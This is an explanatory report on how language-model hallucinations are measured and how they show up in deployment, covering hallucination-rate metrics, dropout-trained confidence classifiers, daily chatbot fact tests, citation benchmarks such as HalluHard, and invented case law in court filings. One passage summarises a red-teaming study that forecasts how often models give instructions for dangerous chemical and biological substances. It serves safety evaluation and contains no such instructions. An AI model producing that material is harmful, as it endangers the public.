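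Even a very small model can get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. To measure that ability, the test would also have to make models answer the questions they declined and count how many of those answers were right.

A high hallucination rate can be misleading in the other direction, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model doesn't answer correctly. A model that gives ten wrong answers to 100 questions has a rate of 20% if it gets 50 right, but 50% if it gets 80 right. Larger models can therefore give fewer wrong answers at the same hallucination rate because they know more.

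The change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows why one metric isn't enough. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, on the earlier version of the test, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22% to 24% of all questions. The newer model declined less often and gained about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the net score stayed level.

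Scoring rules have also begun to change since Kalai and colleagues wrote. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its overall ranking and avoiding hallucinations on it a 5% weight. These weights discourage some guesses. If a model's accuracy and hallucination rate are both 50%, one more guess raises its combined score only if the guess is more than about two-thirds likely to be right. Most of the other components still measure success on tasks.

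### Training for better confidence

Because BAS rewards honest confidence, a developer could in principle use it, or another score with the same property, as a reward in reinforcement learning. The developer could instead leave the assistant unchanged and train a small classifier to estimate from the assistant's internal activity whether an answer is right. The classifier needs examples of wrong answers, which become harder to find as models improve. A classifier trained only on questions the assistant nearly always gets right learns to be confident about everything.

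Hager and colleagues dealt with this by making the assistant worse on purpose. They gave it 1,000 easy questions while randomly switching off parts of its attention layers, a technique called dropout, so that it made mistakes and its internal activity resembled real uncertainty. They trained the classifier on that activity, then applied it to the intact model. The assistant's accuracy therefore doesn't change at all. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, when the classifier judged finished answers:

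| Test | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary classifier | ECE, dropout | Discrimination, ordinary | Discrimination, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7% | 55.1 | 17.9 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and related subjects | 36.6% | 45.5 | 10.0 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ARC-Easy | 92.9% | 5.4 | 19.9 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The method made the classifier much less overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones. Across three models and two hard tests, with the classifier judging either before or after the answer, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases. Discrimination fell in half of the 12, so most of the gain came from lowering confidence overall. Platt scaling does the same, but it needs hard questions with known answers, which dropout does not.

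On GPQA Diamond, the improved classifier had a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.494 for the ordinary one. But assigning every answer the model's overall accuracy, 24.7%, as its probability of being correct would have scored 0.186 (0.247 × 0.753), which is better than either. On MMLU-Pro, the improved classifier scored 0.219, slightly better than the 0.232 from using overall accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the classifier is meant for cases where nobody knows the accuracy in advance, but it shows that the classifier's estimates contained little information about individual answers.

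Better discrimination requires information that the original confidence lacks. Byun and colleagues combined confidence with a second signal that indicates whether an answer is based on the image. One such signal is whether the model's answer probabilities change when the image is altered, because an answer that doesn't depend on the image is probably a guess. Averaged over eight models, adding the signal raised discrimination by 0.05 overall and by 0.07 on questions without fixed answer options. For stated confidence on those open questions, the gain was 0.10.

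## How the gaps appear in deployed systems

An assistant that gives a seriously wrong answer in one of every 100,000 exchanges will probably look flawless in testing, but it will give about 10,000 such answers in a billion exchanges. Some products already operate at this scale. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's claim that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, have 2.5 billion users a month. If each user read just one summary a month, the same failure rate would produce 25,000 seriously wrong summaries.

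The number of failures depends on how much people use a model as well as on its failure rate. If a new model halves the failure rate but people use it three times as much, the number of failures rises by half.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

If every exchange has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − p)^n

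For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the formula gives:

| Exchanges | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 10,000 |

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 test answers with no failures, and a person or an automated grader would have to judge each one.

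Real exchanges don't all have the same failure probability p, because some questions are much riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast failures that a small test doesn't show. They estimated each question's probability of producing a particular bad output, even if it usually produced a harmless one. For n different questions, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of this risk often comes from a few questions, and a larger sample will usually include riskier ones.

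The method takes the ten riskiest questions in a small test and converts each one's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such questions are, and extends the line to rarer questions. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the riskiest question's −ln p by the same factor.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. The value of −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter again, to 5.2, the riskiest of 10,000 questions has a chance of about one in 180. If it falls by a quarter once more, the riskiest of 100,000 has a chance of about one in 50.

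Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from four Anthropic models. When they used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It is therefore useful for judging whether a failure is likely to appear after release, but not for predicting how many times it will.

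The method would be harder to apply to factual mistakes. Jones and colleagues could recognize many dangerous answers by a keyword, but recognizing a wrong answer about an obscure fact requires knowing the right one. The method also assumes that users' questions are of the same kinds, and carry the same risks, as those in the test. This assumption fails when answers go stale, because a question about a company's chief executive becomes much riskier on the day that person resigns. Jones and colleagues note that even data from a trial with real users wouldn't account for changes over time.

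### The same questions every day

Repeating a test every day can catch some of these changes. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes a test in which leading chatbots answered the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Fact-checkers scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

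The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims related to the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An average score can hide this rare-case failure because most people in the UK live in England, where the English rule is correct.

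Only a handful of cases showed clear inconsistency from day to day, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Each chatbot had about 70 attempts at a question over the ten weeks, so a failure that happens on one day in a hundred had about an even chance of appearing. The study can't isolate the effect of the model, because answers may also change when the search results change or the company updates the product.

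Unlike Full Fact's findings, *Introducing NewsBench* gives an error rate for chatbots on news. About 30% of the answers forumai evaluated contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number. This rate counts a long answer with one wrong date the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. AI judges scored the answers and agreed with the consensus of human experts 86% of the time.

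Larger models don't necessarily answer questions about public services better. The Open Data Institute found in its CitizenQuery-UK test that smaller models in many cases did about as well as large commercial ones such as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is now old, so the gap may be different today.

### Conversations that require sources

HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues that requires models to cite sources, more closely resembles professional work because each conversation lasts three turns. After the model answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation.

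An automatic judge then takes up to five factual claims from each answer and checks them against the full text of the cited sources. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so there the judge looks for invented software packages and functions, and a single one makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates for some of the models:

| Model | Law | Research papers | Medicine | Programming |
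|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

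The larger GPT-5 models did much better than the smallest one in law and programming but only slightly better on research papers and medical guidelines. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names appear often on the web, while most details of a paper appear only in its full text. If so, a larger model can learn that a paper exists long before it learns what the paper found.

On research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or wrong source from 39% to 7%. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 28% to 6%, but 52% of its claims still included something the source didn't support. The models couldn't open PDF files from the search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model could cite a paper without having read it. Search didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Claude Opus 4.5 in programming.

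Errors also carry over within a conversation, because the model's input includes its own earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones, and hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the subjects that required citations. In programming, the rates fell, probably because follow-up questions tended to narrow the task.

These rates are much higher than the share of false statements a user would see, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't support it. The judge can also be wrong. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

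Developers' own figures can be far lower. In 2025, OpenAI published hallucination rates for seven of its models without web access, including several versions of GPT-5. The lowest was 0.8%, on one set of questions from LongFact, which tests long answers about concepts and objects. On FActScore, which uses biographies, the rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. Fan and colleagues point out that the web covers LongFact's topics extensively. GPT-5 models can therefore have a rate of around 1% on well-documented topics and 50% to 97% on HalluHard. This difference overstates the effect of rarity because part of it comes from HalluHard's stricter rule about sources.

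Google's FACTS test reports accuracy instead. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The memory and search parts use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. A model may also score low from memory because it declined many questions. A published error rate therefore means little unless readers know the topics, how errors were counted and how refusals were treated. The models in all three sets of figures are about a year old.

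### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted many AI-written court filings citing nonexistent decisions. Training data contains many examples of the fixed citation format but little discussion of most individual decisions. A model can therefore produce a perfectly formatted citation without having learned of a case that fits.

Fan and colleagues found a related pattern with 350 short questions. Models often declined to answer questions about research papers and artworks that the researchers had made up, but were more likely to give false answers about real, obscure ones. The researchers suggest that real but obscure items leave a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess.

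*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers court decisions that deal with such filings. The list had about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that it had 1,600 from 35 countries by June 2026. It had 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

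The count can understate or overstate hallucinations in court. It generally includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. But Charlotin also includes some decisions where a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The list relies partly on contributions from the public, so it may overrepresent countries where more people know about it.

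The tripling in less than a year doesn't show that models got worse. More lawyers may be using AI, judges may be checking more carefully, and a decision can come months after the filing. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no invented citations, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Even if each citation had only a 1% chance of being invented, a filing with 20 citations would have an 18% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

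Specialist legal tools that search a database before answering reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools.

### Tracing a stale, rare and confident answer

Charlotin's list also includes filings that rely on real decisions courts have since overturned, as Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford describes. Such an error can combine all three weaknesses. Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant in November 2026 whether a landlord in a particular state owes interest on a deposit. The assistant cites a 2011 appeals court decision and says it is 95% confident, but the state's supreme court overturned that decision in August 2026, two months after the model's cutoff.

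The case is obscure, with perhaps 40 web pages that discuss it, but all of those in the training data treat it as valid. The model therefore has consistent evidence for an answer that is no longer true. A larger model would be more likely to remember the case, and so more likely to cite it. The safeguards differ in whether they would catch the error:

| Safeguard | Would it catch the error? | Main cost |
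|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes, if the model finds and opens the new ruling | Extra computation and a longer wait |
| Declining below 80% confidence | No | Some right answers lost |
| Automatic check that the case exists | No, because it does | One database lookup per citation |
| Automatic check for later rulings | Yes, once the database lists the new ruling | A lookup per citation and access to a legal database |
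| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer looks for later rulings | Several minutes per citation |

Search works only if the model uses the right query. A search for the landlord's duties may return the 40 old pages, while a search for later rulings on the case is much more likely to return the new one. Walters and colleagues' finding that stale answers were rarer when a model opened and cited a page also applies here. Extra reasoning is a poor substitute for search because it can't supply a ruling that is missing from the model's training data. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that reasoning raised fact-checking scores by only 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Web search helped more, but inconsistently.

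Missing knowledge can also make a model confidently reject something true. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes such an error in a small firm's AI news filter. The filter picked out a new Anthropic standard for controlling laboratory equipment, but a later triage step dismissed the story as probably invented because details such as a quantum computer's laser seemed implausible. Opening one page on Anthropic's site showed that the standard was real. Such a check is quick enough to run before discarding any story about a recent event.

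Abstention would help only if the model's confidence reflected the risk that the law had changed. Elbadry and colleagues found that confidence was nearly useless for detecting outdated facts, while a classifier based on the model's internal activity did much better. A developer could use such a classifier to trigger a search instead of a refusal, so a false alarm would use some extra computation without withholding a correct answer.

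Telling a model not to guess can prevent a different kind of error. In a small test reported in *Calling the AI bluff*, the company Earn Honest Dollar asked 16 models to extract details from web pages, including some details that weren't there. Each page contained a tempting wrong answer, such as an old price where the current one was missing. Telling the models to leave missing fields empty and not guess cut invented answers from 70.7% to 20.2%. The test scored only pages without the requested detail, so a model that left every field empty would have had a perfect score. The instruction also wouldn't help in the deposit case, because the model has no reason to treat its answer as a guess.

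Human review can catch the error but takes a lot of time. Fan and colleagues' annotators took about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims about research papers, roughly five minutes per claim. If one answer in 1,000 contains an error like the one about the deposit and each answer takes five minutes to check, reviewers will spend about 83 hours for every error they find. If they check only the answers that rely on a court decision, and 5% of answers do, the time falls to about four hours. Reviewers must also look up later rulings themselves instead of judging whether the answer sounds right. People often follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of an error or trust the system more than themselves, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.
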